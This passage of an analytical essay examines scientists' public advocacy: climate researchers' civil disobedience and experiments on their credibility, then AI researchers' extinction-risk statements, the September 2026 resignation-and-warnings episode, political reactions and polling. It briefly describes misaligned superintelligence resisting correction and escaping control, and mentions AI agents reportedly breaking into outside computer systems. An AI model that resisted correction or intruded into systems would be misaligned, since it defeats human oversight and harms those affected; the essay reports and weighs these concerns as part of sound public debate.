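Many of these researchers belong to Scientist Rebellion, an international group whose founders include the astrophysicist Tim Hewlett. The California radio station KCRW reported that more than 1,200 scientists protested in 26 countries on 6 April 2022, two days after the IPCC published a report on cutting emissions. *Science in Resistance*, Racimo's first-person account of the movement, describes hundreds breaking the law that month in more than 28 countries. Both figures could be right, since some protesters may have stayed within the law.

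Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, spent that afternoon chained to the doors of a JPMorgan Chase building in Los Angeles with a physicist, an engineer and a science teacher. They wore white lab coats and had picked the bank because campaign groups ranked it as the biggest funder of new fossil fuel projects. LAist's *Climate Scientists Chained Themselves To A Downtown Bank's Doors* reports that more than 50 officers with riot gear gathered outside and that the four men faced a trespassing charge. "We're not joking, we're not lying, we're not exaggerating," Kalmus said during the protest.

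In *I Was Just Forced to Resign from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory*, a June 2026 newsletter post, Kalmus recalls that his employer reprimanded him after two arrests and warned that he would lose his job if he was arrested again. Police arrested him a third time, but he stayed at the laboratory until 2026, when he resigned over a rule requiring employees to work on site.

Rose Abramoff, who studied carbon in soils at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, faced more serious consequences. After she chained herself to the White House fence in April 2022, the laboratory told her to make it clearer that she was acting on her own behalf. That November, police arrested her and Kalmus at a protest at Charlotte's airport, according to WUNC's *For her climate protests (and arrests), a scientist loses her job* (2023). On 15 December they walked onto a stage at the annual meeting of the American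 Geophysical Union (AGU) in Chicago with a banner urging scientists to get out of the lab and into the streets. The interruption lasted less than a minute, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2023). The AGU expelled both and withdrew their research from the programme. Oak Ridge dismissed Abramoff on 3 January 2023.

HEATED's *What really happened at AGU?* reports that managers dismissed Abramoff on the grounds that she had misused government resources and broken the code of business ethics. The laboratory added in a statement that employees' outside activities must "maintain public confidence in our science". Abramoff had considered a lunchtime session her own time. The laboratory declined to comment further, so we don't know which resources it meant or whether it had evidence that public confidence had suffered. It had kept her on through three arrests and then dismissed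 her after a protest with no arrests, which suggests that it objected more to the use of a professional meeting than to the lawbreaking.

Kalmus took part in the same minute-long protest on stage. His laboratory's ethics office kept him under review for a year, which he says damaged his health, but the laboratory didn't fire him. The penalty for protesting therefore depends a great deal on the employer.

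Other scientists were divided. More than 1,200 AGU members signed a letter objecting to the expulsions, according to Sierra Club's *Meet Rose Abramoff, Climate Scientist Turned Climate Activist*, and the AGU later reinstated the pair's research and encouraged them to take part in its 2023 meeting. But Mika Tosca, the climate scientist who moderated the interrupted session, was disappointed, although she generally supported disruptive activism. Tosca complained that the media cared only about a 15-second protest and ignored the panel.

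European courts have been harder on protesters. Scientist Rebellion publishes a list of prosecutions, which is sympathetic to the defendants. A German court convicted the biologist Cornelia Huth of coercion and fined her for blocking a road in Munich, and several scientists spent about a week in custody over protests there. Hewlett received a three-month suspended sentence in Britain for throwing paint at Shell's London headquarters. In France, however, a judge acquitted the biologist Frank Lafont, who had joined an occupation of the natural history museum in Paris. The judge ruled that the protesters had acted out of necessity.

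Only a few people on the list study the climate. The others include astrophysicists, a mathematician, a professor of philosophy and a teacher of physical education. Their arrests give the public little evidence of what climate researchers think.

### What an arrest tells people

The best-known defence of such protests is *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action* (2022), by Capstick, Thierry and four colleagues. Its central argument is that people give more weight to conduct when the person accepts risk or discomfort for a shared goal. Scientists have issued written warnings for decades, but writing another paper requires no such sacrifice. If a scientist is willing to go to jail, the public can see that she believes the evidence is as bad as she says.

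Capstick and colleagues argue that civil disobedience is justified if fundamental rights are under unjust threat, the protest could work and avoids harm, and other methods have failed. They add that protesters should respect the law in general and accept the risk of arrest. Capstick and colleagues think the climate crisis easily meets the last-resort condition because governments have ignored decades of warnings. This is the most disputable step in their argument. Some governments did ignore the warnings, but others heard them and decided that faster emissions cuts would cost too much. A protester who treats that decision as a failure to listen is assuming it was wrong.

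Critics worry that when a scientist is arrested, people mostly learn which side the scientist is on. Thürmer and colleagues cite research in which the public associated activists with being militant, self-righteous and ideologically biased, and a scientist who joins them may acquire the same reputation. Ulf Büntgen instead fears that commitment will bias the research itself. Capstick and colleagues reply that no one can communicate science to society in a value-neutral way, and that calmly handing evidence to people in power suits those who want nothing to change. They also suggest that fears about credibility may be misplaced, but the studies they cite are about advocacy. One of these, an experiment by John Kotcher, used Facebook posts, so it doesn't show how people react to an arrest. Capstick and all five colleagues declared that they had taken part in groups that carry out civil disobedience.

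Capstick and the critics could both be right, because an arrest removes one suspicion and may strengthen another. Suppose a listener can think of three reasons why a scientist sounds alarmed. The evidence may have convinced her, her politics may have convinced her, or she may be exaggerating to get attention. The listener thinks these are 50%, 30% and 20% likely. Suppose also that one in 100 scientists convinced by evidence would accept arrest, but only one in 1,000 exaggerators. What the listener should conclude from an arrest then depends on how willing the politically motivated scientists are:

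| Reason for the alarm | Before the arrest | After, if political scientists are as willing as those convinced by evidence | After, if they are three times as willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 50% | 61% | 35% |
| Politics | 30% | 37% | 63% |
| Exaggeration | 20% | 2% | 1% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The arrest makes it very unlikely that the scientist is exaggerating, as Capstick would expect. It makes her findings more believable only to a listener who doesn't think that getting arrested is mainly something partisans do. Even then, it shows only that she is sincere, and her findings could still be wrong.

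### How many scientists protest

Fabian Dablander of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues surveyed 9,220 researchers from all disciplines, not just climate science, in 115 countries for *Climate change engagement of scientists* (2024). According to the University of Amsterdam (2024), 29% of respondents had engaged in climate advocacy, 23% had joined a legal protest and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience. About half said they were willing to do some of these things in future.

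The 10% is probably too high to apply to scientists everywhere. The world has several million researchers, so it would mean that hundreds of thousands had taken part in civil disobedience over the climate. Scientist Rebellion's day of protest in April 2022 drew only about 1,200. Researchers who care about climate change were probably more likely to answer a survey about it, and 83% of respondents were worried "quite a bit" or "a great deal". Some may also have counted fairly mild acts as civil disobedience.

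The survey is more useful for understanding what holds scientists back. Dablander's team distinguish between becoming willing to protest and actually doing it. Scientists may be unwilling because they doubt that protest works, feel that activists are not their sort of people, or fear losing credibility or suffering reprisals. Those who are willing then face practical obstacles, such as a lack of time or not knowing any group to join. If protesting does not in fact damage their credibility, some scientists are staying away because of a mistaken fear.

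### Joining a protest or only endorsing it

In 2024, R. S. Friedman published the first experiment on civil disobedience by scientists. College students read a mock newspaper article about a scientist's research on a global decline in wind speeds. They worried more about climate change if the article mentioned that the scientist had been in trouble with the police for protesting, and they found the scientist no less credible. But the students leaned left and mostly supported environmental action, so they were an especially sympathetic audience for a protester.

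*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) used a much larger and more varied sample of 2,856 Americans. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected data. This prevents researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results.

Every participant read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In half of the versions, the protest was a legal march, and in the other half it was a blockade that ended in arrests. Depending on the version, Dr Alex Fraser, an invented environmental scientist, joined the protest, endorsed it without taking part, or did not appear.

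People trusted Fraser about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it. The Bayes factor gave only weak support for no difference, because that hypothesis predicted the data just 1.85 times as well as the hypothesis of some difference. However, "some difference" includes a gain in trust, and trust ratings were slightly higher when he joined. About 950 people read each version of Fraser's role, so the study could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.13 standard deviations, by the rough formula applied to Kotcher's study. Joining instead of endorsing is therefore unlikely to cause a substantial loss of trust.

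The evidence about environmental scientists in general was much stronger. The researchers asked everyone about them, including people whose article didn't mention Fraser, and the data were 38 times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference as under the alternative.

Fraser's support didn't help the protesters either. It didn't turn readers against drilling, make them like the activists more, or affect how much of a possible $100 prize they chose to give to an environmental group. The form of the protest mattered more. Readers considered the blockade far more radical than the march and supported its participants less.

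The experiment may have understated Fraser's influence, whether positive or negative. Only 29% of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist taking part in or endorsing the protest when asked to summarise the article. Every version of the article also included a paragraph about what scientists say on limiting warming, so readers who did not read about Fraser still saw some scientific support for the protest.

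### Activists and non-activists

Dablander and colleagues conclude that scientists can protest without compromising their credibility. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because Fraser took the protesters' side in every version of the experiment in which he appeared. If readers lose trust in a scientist as soon as he endorses a protest, the experiment could not detect that loss. It needed a version in which Fraser did his research without supporting the protest.

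Thürmer and colleagues compared how people see scientists who engage in activism and scientists who communicate with the public in other ways. In their first study, 491 Americans each read statements by two environmental scientists. One belonged to activist groups, went to rallies and wrote to politicians. The other gave interviews and wrote articles for the public. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent, at 5.44 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.65 for the other scientist, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but no less moral or friendly, and agreed with both scientists' statements to about the same extent.

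Even this small gap may not come from the rallies. The activist in the study also said that their work was closely aligned with their politics and that they saw no strong divide between their research and their activism, while the communicator called themselves "a neutral expert". The gap might be smaller, or absent, for a scientist who goes to rallies but keeps them separate from their research.

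In the second study, 636 Americans read about a scientist who organised street protests and urged people to take drastic action. Police had recently arrested this scientist for trying to block trains carrying methane gas or plastic goods into a port. The comparison scientist taught classes, organised a series of lectures and answered questions from students and colleagues. The results were much worse for the activist:

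| | Arrested activist | Non-activist | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the scientist's findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Trust in others in the same field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Reader's intention to act (0–10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

The drop in credibility is nearly twice the smallest effect that Kotcher's study could reliably detect. Trust in the field fell less, but that drop would affect more people, including colleagues who never chose to protest. Another concern for protesters, in the last row, is that people were less inclined to save energy or buy sustainable products after reading about the arrested scientist.

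The activist's ratings were still well above the middle of every trust scale. People respected the arrested scientist, only less than the teacher.

### Why the second study may exaggerate the loss

Each person read about both scientists, one after the other. This makes a study more sensitive, because it compares ratings from the same person, but it also draws attention to the contrast. Someone who has just read about a helpful teacher may judge an arrested protester more harshly than someone who reads only about the protester. In real life, people who see a scientist arrested on the news don't usually read about a helpful colleague first.

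The comparison scientist was also described in unusually appealing terms, as someone who openly answers questions and gives "evidence-based information". Participants then rated both scientists on qualities such as "helpful" and "honest". Some of the gap may therefore come from the description raising the teacher's ratings rather than from activism lowering the activist's. A third description, of someone who simply did research, would have separated these two effects.

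Even participants who described themselves as activists rated the arrested scientist's findings 0.78 points lower than the teacher's. If we assume that arrests don't bother sympathisers, those 0.78 points measure the teacher's advantage, and the arrest can explain less than half of the overall gap of 1.44 points. Its effect would then fall to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. This is only a guess, because arrests may bother sympathisers too.

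Researchers could remove the problem of contrast without a new experiment by comparing only the ratings each person gave to the first scientist they read about. This is possible because Thürmer and colleagues randomised the order of the descriptions and published their data. The comparison would have about 318 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.22 reliably, but it would not correct for the flattering description of the teacher.

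The larger effect in the second study also doesn't prove that breaking the law is more than three times as damaging as going to rallies, because the two studies used different comparison scientists, main measures and recruitment methods.

Thürmer and colleagues say their results conflict with earlier work because neither earlier experiment included a scientist who was not an activist. This explanation fits Dablander's experiment well. It fits Friedman's less clearly, because Thürmer and colleagues describe one of Friedman's scientists as just teaching. That scientist may also have urged readers to take action, which would still make him an advocate of sorts.

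The missing comparison can't explain the conflicting findings on spillover to other scientists, since a third of Dablander's participants read an article without Fraser. But the two teams asked different questions. Dablander's team asked about environmental scientists in general, while Thürmer's asked about a narrow field, such as research on how consumer products add to greenhouse gases, immediately after participants had rated a researcher in it. Most participants had never heard of anyone else in that field. Spillover may be real for small, obscure specialities but too small to notice for environmental science as a whole.

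I read the two together as suggesting that publicly siding with protesters reduces a scientist's credibility in the United States, probably by less than half a standard deviation, and that joining them in person reduces it only a little more.

### Who reacted most and least

The loss in Thürmer's second study was largest among people who did not consider themselves activists. They rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 5.98, compared with 7.79 for the teacher's. Activists rated them at 8.10 and 8.88, and their trust in the scientist's field hardly changed. The loss was also larger among people who were further to the right, had less trust in science or did less for the environment in daily life. The arrested scientist's findings lost more credibility among older people than among younger people.

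The people put off by a protest are mostly those a climate campaign still has to persuade. A scientist whose friends are activists may therefore think a protest succeeded even though it alienated the people she hoped to reach.

In the first study, the people most inclined to believe in conspiracies rated the activist and the communicator about equally competent. The researchers had thought that such people might be especially suspicious of activist scientists. Perhaps these people assume that a scientist who claims to be neutral is hiding something.

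Dablander and colleagues found no such divisions. Republicans trusted Fraser much less than Democrats did, but whether he joined the protest or only endorsed it made no more difference to one party's trust than to the other's. This fits the idea that people who dislike protest already trusted him less because he had endorsed it.

All of these participants were American. Dablander and colleagues mention research by Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald in which scientists' activism raised credibility in some countries and lowered it in none, so the American results may not apply elsewhere.

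### Aims other than approval

Protesters often don't expect people to like them. Thürmer and colleagues acknowledge that they may want to attract news coverage, recruit members or put pressure on a company or a minister, and that a protest can do these things while annoying most people who hear about it. After Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, disrupted London in 2019, Parliament supported a motion declaring a climate emergency. Capstick and colleagues also cite an analysis of campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world, which found that campaigns using civil disobedience were more likely to succeed. The campaigns able to organise it were probably stronger to begin with, which may explain part of their success.

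This evidence is about protest in general and doesn't show what scientists add by taking part as scientists. Dablander's experiment suggests that they add very little to the persuasiveness of an article about a protest. But the researchers gave everyone an article to read, so they couldn't measure whether a scientist's presence makes a newspaper more likely to report the protest. Tosca's complaint about the Chicago meeting suggests that it sometimes does.

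Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists could limit the damage by protesting as private citizens, as Oak Ridge had asked Abramoff to do. That would protect a scientist's reputation only if people accepted the distinction, and Tamsin Edwards found that audiences ignored a similar disclaimer. It would also weaken the signal that Capstick values, because an arrest can show how seriously an expert takes the evidence only if the public knows she is an expert. Kalmus and his companions wore lab coats so that people would know they were scientists.

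Scientists who don't want to take that risk can still help. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* (Perrin, Capstick and colleagues, 2025) suggests working behind the scenes, supporting movements from within universities, or doing research that makes campaigns more effective. The public would probably notice this work less than an arrest, but a scientist who hid it might lose more trust if it came out later.

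## AI researchers' public statements on extinction risk

AI researchers who fear that AI could cause human extinction have mostly signed statements and posted online instead of blocking roads. Many of them worry that a company will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, before anyone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A system with the wrong goals might resist correction, and its makers might be unable to stop it if it were much more capable than they are.

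Two American non-profit groups published the three best-known statements about this danger:

| Statement | What it called for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | 31,810 |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | More than 350 at release |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it | More than 134,000 |

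The totals are a poor measure of relative support among experts, because anyone could sign the first and third statements, while the first 350 signers of the second were executives, researchers and engineers working in AI.

### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would agree on rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, audits, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

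The standard "beyond a reasonable doubt" puts a heavy burden of proof on developers, whereas scientists usually put the burden on whoever raises the alarm. If the standard means being 95% sure that a system is safe, a laboratory should stop whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. By the formula for inductive risk, that threshold is right if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless pause. Someone who thinks civilisation is at stake will easily accept that ratio.

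Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). He had a point, since the letter didn't explain how to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests measuring the computation used in training, and concedes that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. It also acknowledges that somebody maliciously added false names to the list of signers, and that some real signers disagreed with parts of the letter.

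Few people at the leading laboratories signed. Elon Musk signed, and he now runs his own AI company, xAI. The laboratories did not stop, and Business Today's *Father of AI Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban superintelligent AI* (2025) describes the plea as largely unheeded.

The letter may also have made later warnings easier to dismiss. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blog post, says that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. For this reason, the blogger, who declined to sign the letter, now regrets having been glad that it existed. This is one campaigner's impression, but it is plausible that an unpopular demand could discredit people who never made it.

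### Twenty-two words

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose a policy or give a probability or date.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that the statement was short because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message.

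Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 90% of worried experts like each of 30 proposals, and that liking one tells us nothing about whether someone likes another. The share who like all 30 is then:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4%

The true figure would be higher, because people who agree on one point tend to agree on others, and people sign letters they only mostly agree with. But each added demand still gives some people a reason to refuse.

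The signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The list includes two people well known in the climate debate, the campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed when the statement came out, nor had any of Meta's leaders. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names.

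The sentence is so broad that a signature reveals very little about the signer's views. Altman favoured government licences for the most powerful models and an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy, while other signers had wanted an immediate pause. People who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign. A company head could also sign and go on building larger systems as fast as possible without breaking a promise.

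The organisers intended the statement to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously, so that others would feel able to admit that they did too, rather than to set out a plan. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their fears only in private. The names therefore mattered more than the proposals, and after May 2023 it was hard to maintain that only a few eccentrics held this view.

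The sentence is still advocacy by Gavin Schmidt's definition, because it states what people should do. It most resembles the harmless Facebook post in which Dr Wilson urged people to act without saying how.

### A ban with conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and strong public support for proceeding.

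*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists as signatories Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. It doesn't list Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 statement, though some of their employees did sign, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute. The wider political range and the absence of the company heads both make sense, because people with no stake in AI give up nothing by supporting a ban, while a company head who signed would be calling for a prohibition on what the company was trying to build.

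Scientists would mostly determine whether the first condition was met, and the public would determine the second. This is roughly the division Stephen Schneider recommended between estimating the odds and deciding what to do. But the statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many must agree, or what level of safety is enough. In climate science, the IPCC decides what counts as agreement, though even with that process governments argued for three days over a few words.

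Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". One country's ban would not stop the others, so enforcement would need a global body with enormous power, which he considered dangerous in itself. He also couldn't see how research could continue if nobody was allowed to build a system until someone had proved it safe.

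The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they share a goal before they work out a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. I think Tegmark is right that a call for a ban needn't include the legislation, but his example doesn't address Ball's hardest problem, which is that a country that stops work on superintelligence is still exposed to other countries' work on it. A ban on child labour doesn't have this problem, because it protects a country's own children whatever its neighbours do.

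Even signers and critics who read the text closely disagreed about what it meant. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it a "Stop AI" letter. One blogger thought it need not affect ordinary AI development for years if superintelligence was as distant as the critics believed.

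### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He added that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out.

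*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views within two days. The post came at a receptive moment. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had voiced similar fears only days before, and there had been recent reports of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems.

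Several researchers quickly supported him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints many of their posts, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher.

| Researcher | Position | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade |
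| Samuel Marks | Researcher at Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction, and senior staff generally worry more |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | No viable scientific plan yet for the risks of self-improving AI |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | No estimate for literal extinction, but humanity will need luck to avoid a bad outcome |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone |
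| Paul Christiano | Former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre | A "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | A 10% chance of extinction is a reasonable estimate |

Coxon's most famous sentence is about what AI developers believe, and Marks, Turner and Wang are well placed to comment on that. They mainly confirmed that many of their colleagues share the fear. Their statements are useful evidence of opinion inside the companies, but only indirect evidence of the danger. They are also incomplete evidence of opinion, because employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post, and Marks's remark about senior staff is based on an impression rather than a survey.

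The researchers also endorsed different claims. Christiano wrote of losing control, which might not kill anyone. Hubinger's decade runs until 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030. If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. This is only a rough guide, because Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum and may expect the risk to be concentrated in certain years. Still, someone can agree with Coxon that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 and think it very unlikely.

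Hubinger also gave a reason, saying he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. That reason is more useful than the percentage because other experts can examine it.

### President Trump's response

On 10 September a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI might lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He worried that China might win the race to develop AI, though he thought America was about a year ahead. A senior Pentagon official also rejected the warnings, although members of Congress from both parties were calling for new rules.

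On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first, which is to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman and Musk endorsed the proposal at once.

Trump's language then became harsher. On 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). He said AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (The Express Tribune, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, 2026). He also called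 the fear of extinction a hoax, a word he had earlier used about climate change (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

Trump's argument that American caution could hand the lead to China deserves an answer. That would be a drawback of slowing down, but it has no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous. If Hubinger is right, superintelligence could be fatal whether China or the United States builds it. Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That might be a good reason not to pass new laws, if officials were willing to use that power.

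### Warnings as advertising

Critics often object that talk of extinction benefits AI companies because it makes their products seem extraordinarily powerful. Critics of the 2023 pause letter complained that it fed the hype. *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites a 2024 paper in *AI and Ethics* as arguing that such stories can steer public debate towards the interests of a few companies.

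Coxon has the best reply to the charge of exaggerating for personal advantage. He left Anthropic about two months before his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up the shares makes that motive less likely, as an arrest at a protest does for a climate scientist.

The reply is weaker for people who kept their jobs. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's writers asked whether employees would do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public. Their scepticism is fair, because it is easy to make an offer that nobody can take up. Researchers who stay also argue that they can make the work safer from inside, or that a more reckless company would take their employer's place. Those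 may be good reasons, but they are also convenient for people in well-paid jobs, and an outsider can't easily tell the difference.

The objection also fails to separate a speaker's intent from a warning's effect. A frightened researcher may attract investors without meaning to. Even if warnings do raise a company's share price, that is not evidence for or against their truth.

### Distraction from present harms

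Other critics argue that fear of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and fraud. Both organising groups denied intending this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address existing harms as well, and the Future of Life Institute pointed to its support for laws against them. But a warning can distract people even if nobody intends it to.

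Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

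These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. They address only part of the objection, though, because critics are often thinking of parliaments' limited time and research funders' limited money. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's post.

### Numbers without a method

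When Hansen told the Senate he was 99% confident, he could support the figure with a century of temperature data and a standard deviation. Hubinger presented his 10% estimate as a personal opinion with no calculation behind it. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so any such estimate is mostly judgement.

Survey evidence suggests these judgements are unsteady. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%. When they asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is one way that outcome could happen, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

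Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hubinger, Marks and Wang work at the same company and presumably hear the same arguments, so their views are closer to one independent estimate than to three.

Still, a warning doesn't require a precise number. Most people would think human extinction far more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary scare, so by the formula for inductive risk, even a researcher who puts the chance at 1% has good reason to speak. That argument supports warning people, but choosing between a pause, a licence and a ban requires a better idea of how likely extinction is and how much each measure would reduce the risk. Wolfe's approach of declining to give a figure and explaining why he was afraid seems at least as honest as Hubinger's.

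### What the polls measured

Pollsters have asked Americans about the danger in several ways:

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poll cited by the Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% said yes |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

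The ten-point jump in two weeks, after three years of little change, probably reflects differences in the questions rather than a shift in opinion. Politico asked how large the risk was, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and someone can be concerned about a danger they consider small. "Destroy" is also a stronger word than "threaten". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked a different question again and found that most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a car crash to human extinction.

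The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one question repeated from March. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the earlier poll. So the month's warnings don't seem to have changed people's general opinion of AI, though they could have changed what people thought about extinction. Respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), which fits what Hoes and Gilardi found.

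Support for slowing down depends just as much on the choices offered. When Politico offered two options, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted to slow down. Many of those who chose a pause might have picked something milder if it had been offered.

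Politico also asked whether the warnings were sincere. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Respondents had to choose between these motives, though one person can have both. The question was also about "AI leaders", so it doesn't measure what people think of a researcher such as Coxon who gave up money to speak. It also can't show whether speaking out raised or lowered anyone's trust, which would take a vignette experiment like the ones on climate scientists.

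People can also believe that someone is sincere without trusting them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are about right, at least a quarter of Americans think these leaders mean what they say about extinction but don't trust them.

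## AI researchers before legislatures

Witnesses at a legislative hearing control their message less than people who sign a statement or post online. Legislators ask them what will happen and what the law should be, sometimes in the same question. When James Hansen testified in 1988, he could keep mostly to findings because other witnesses called for emissions cuts. AI researchers who testify have usually presented findings, forecasts and proposals themselves.

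### The Senate hearings of 2023

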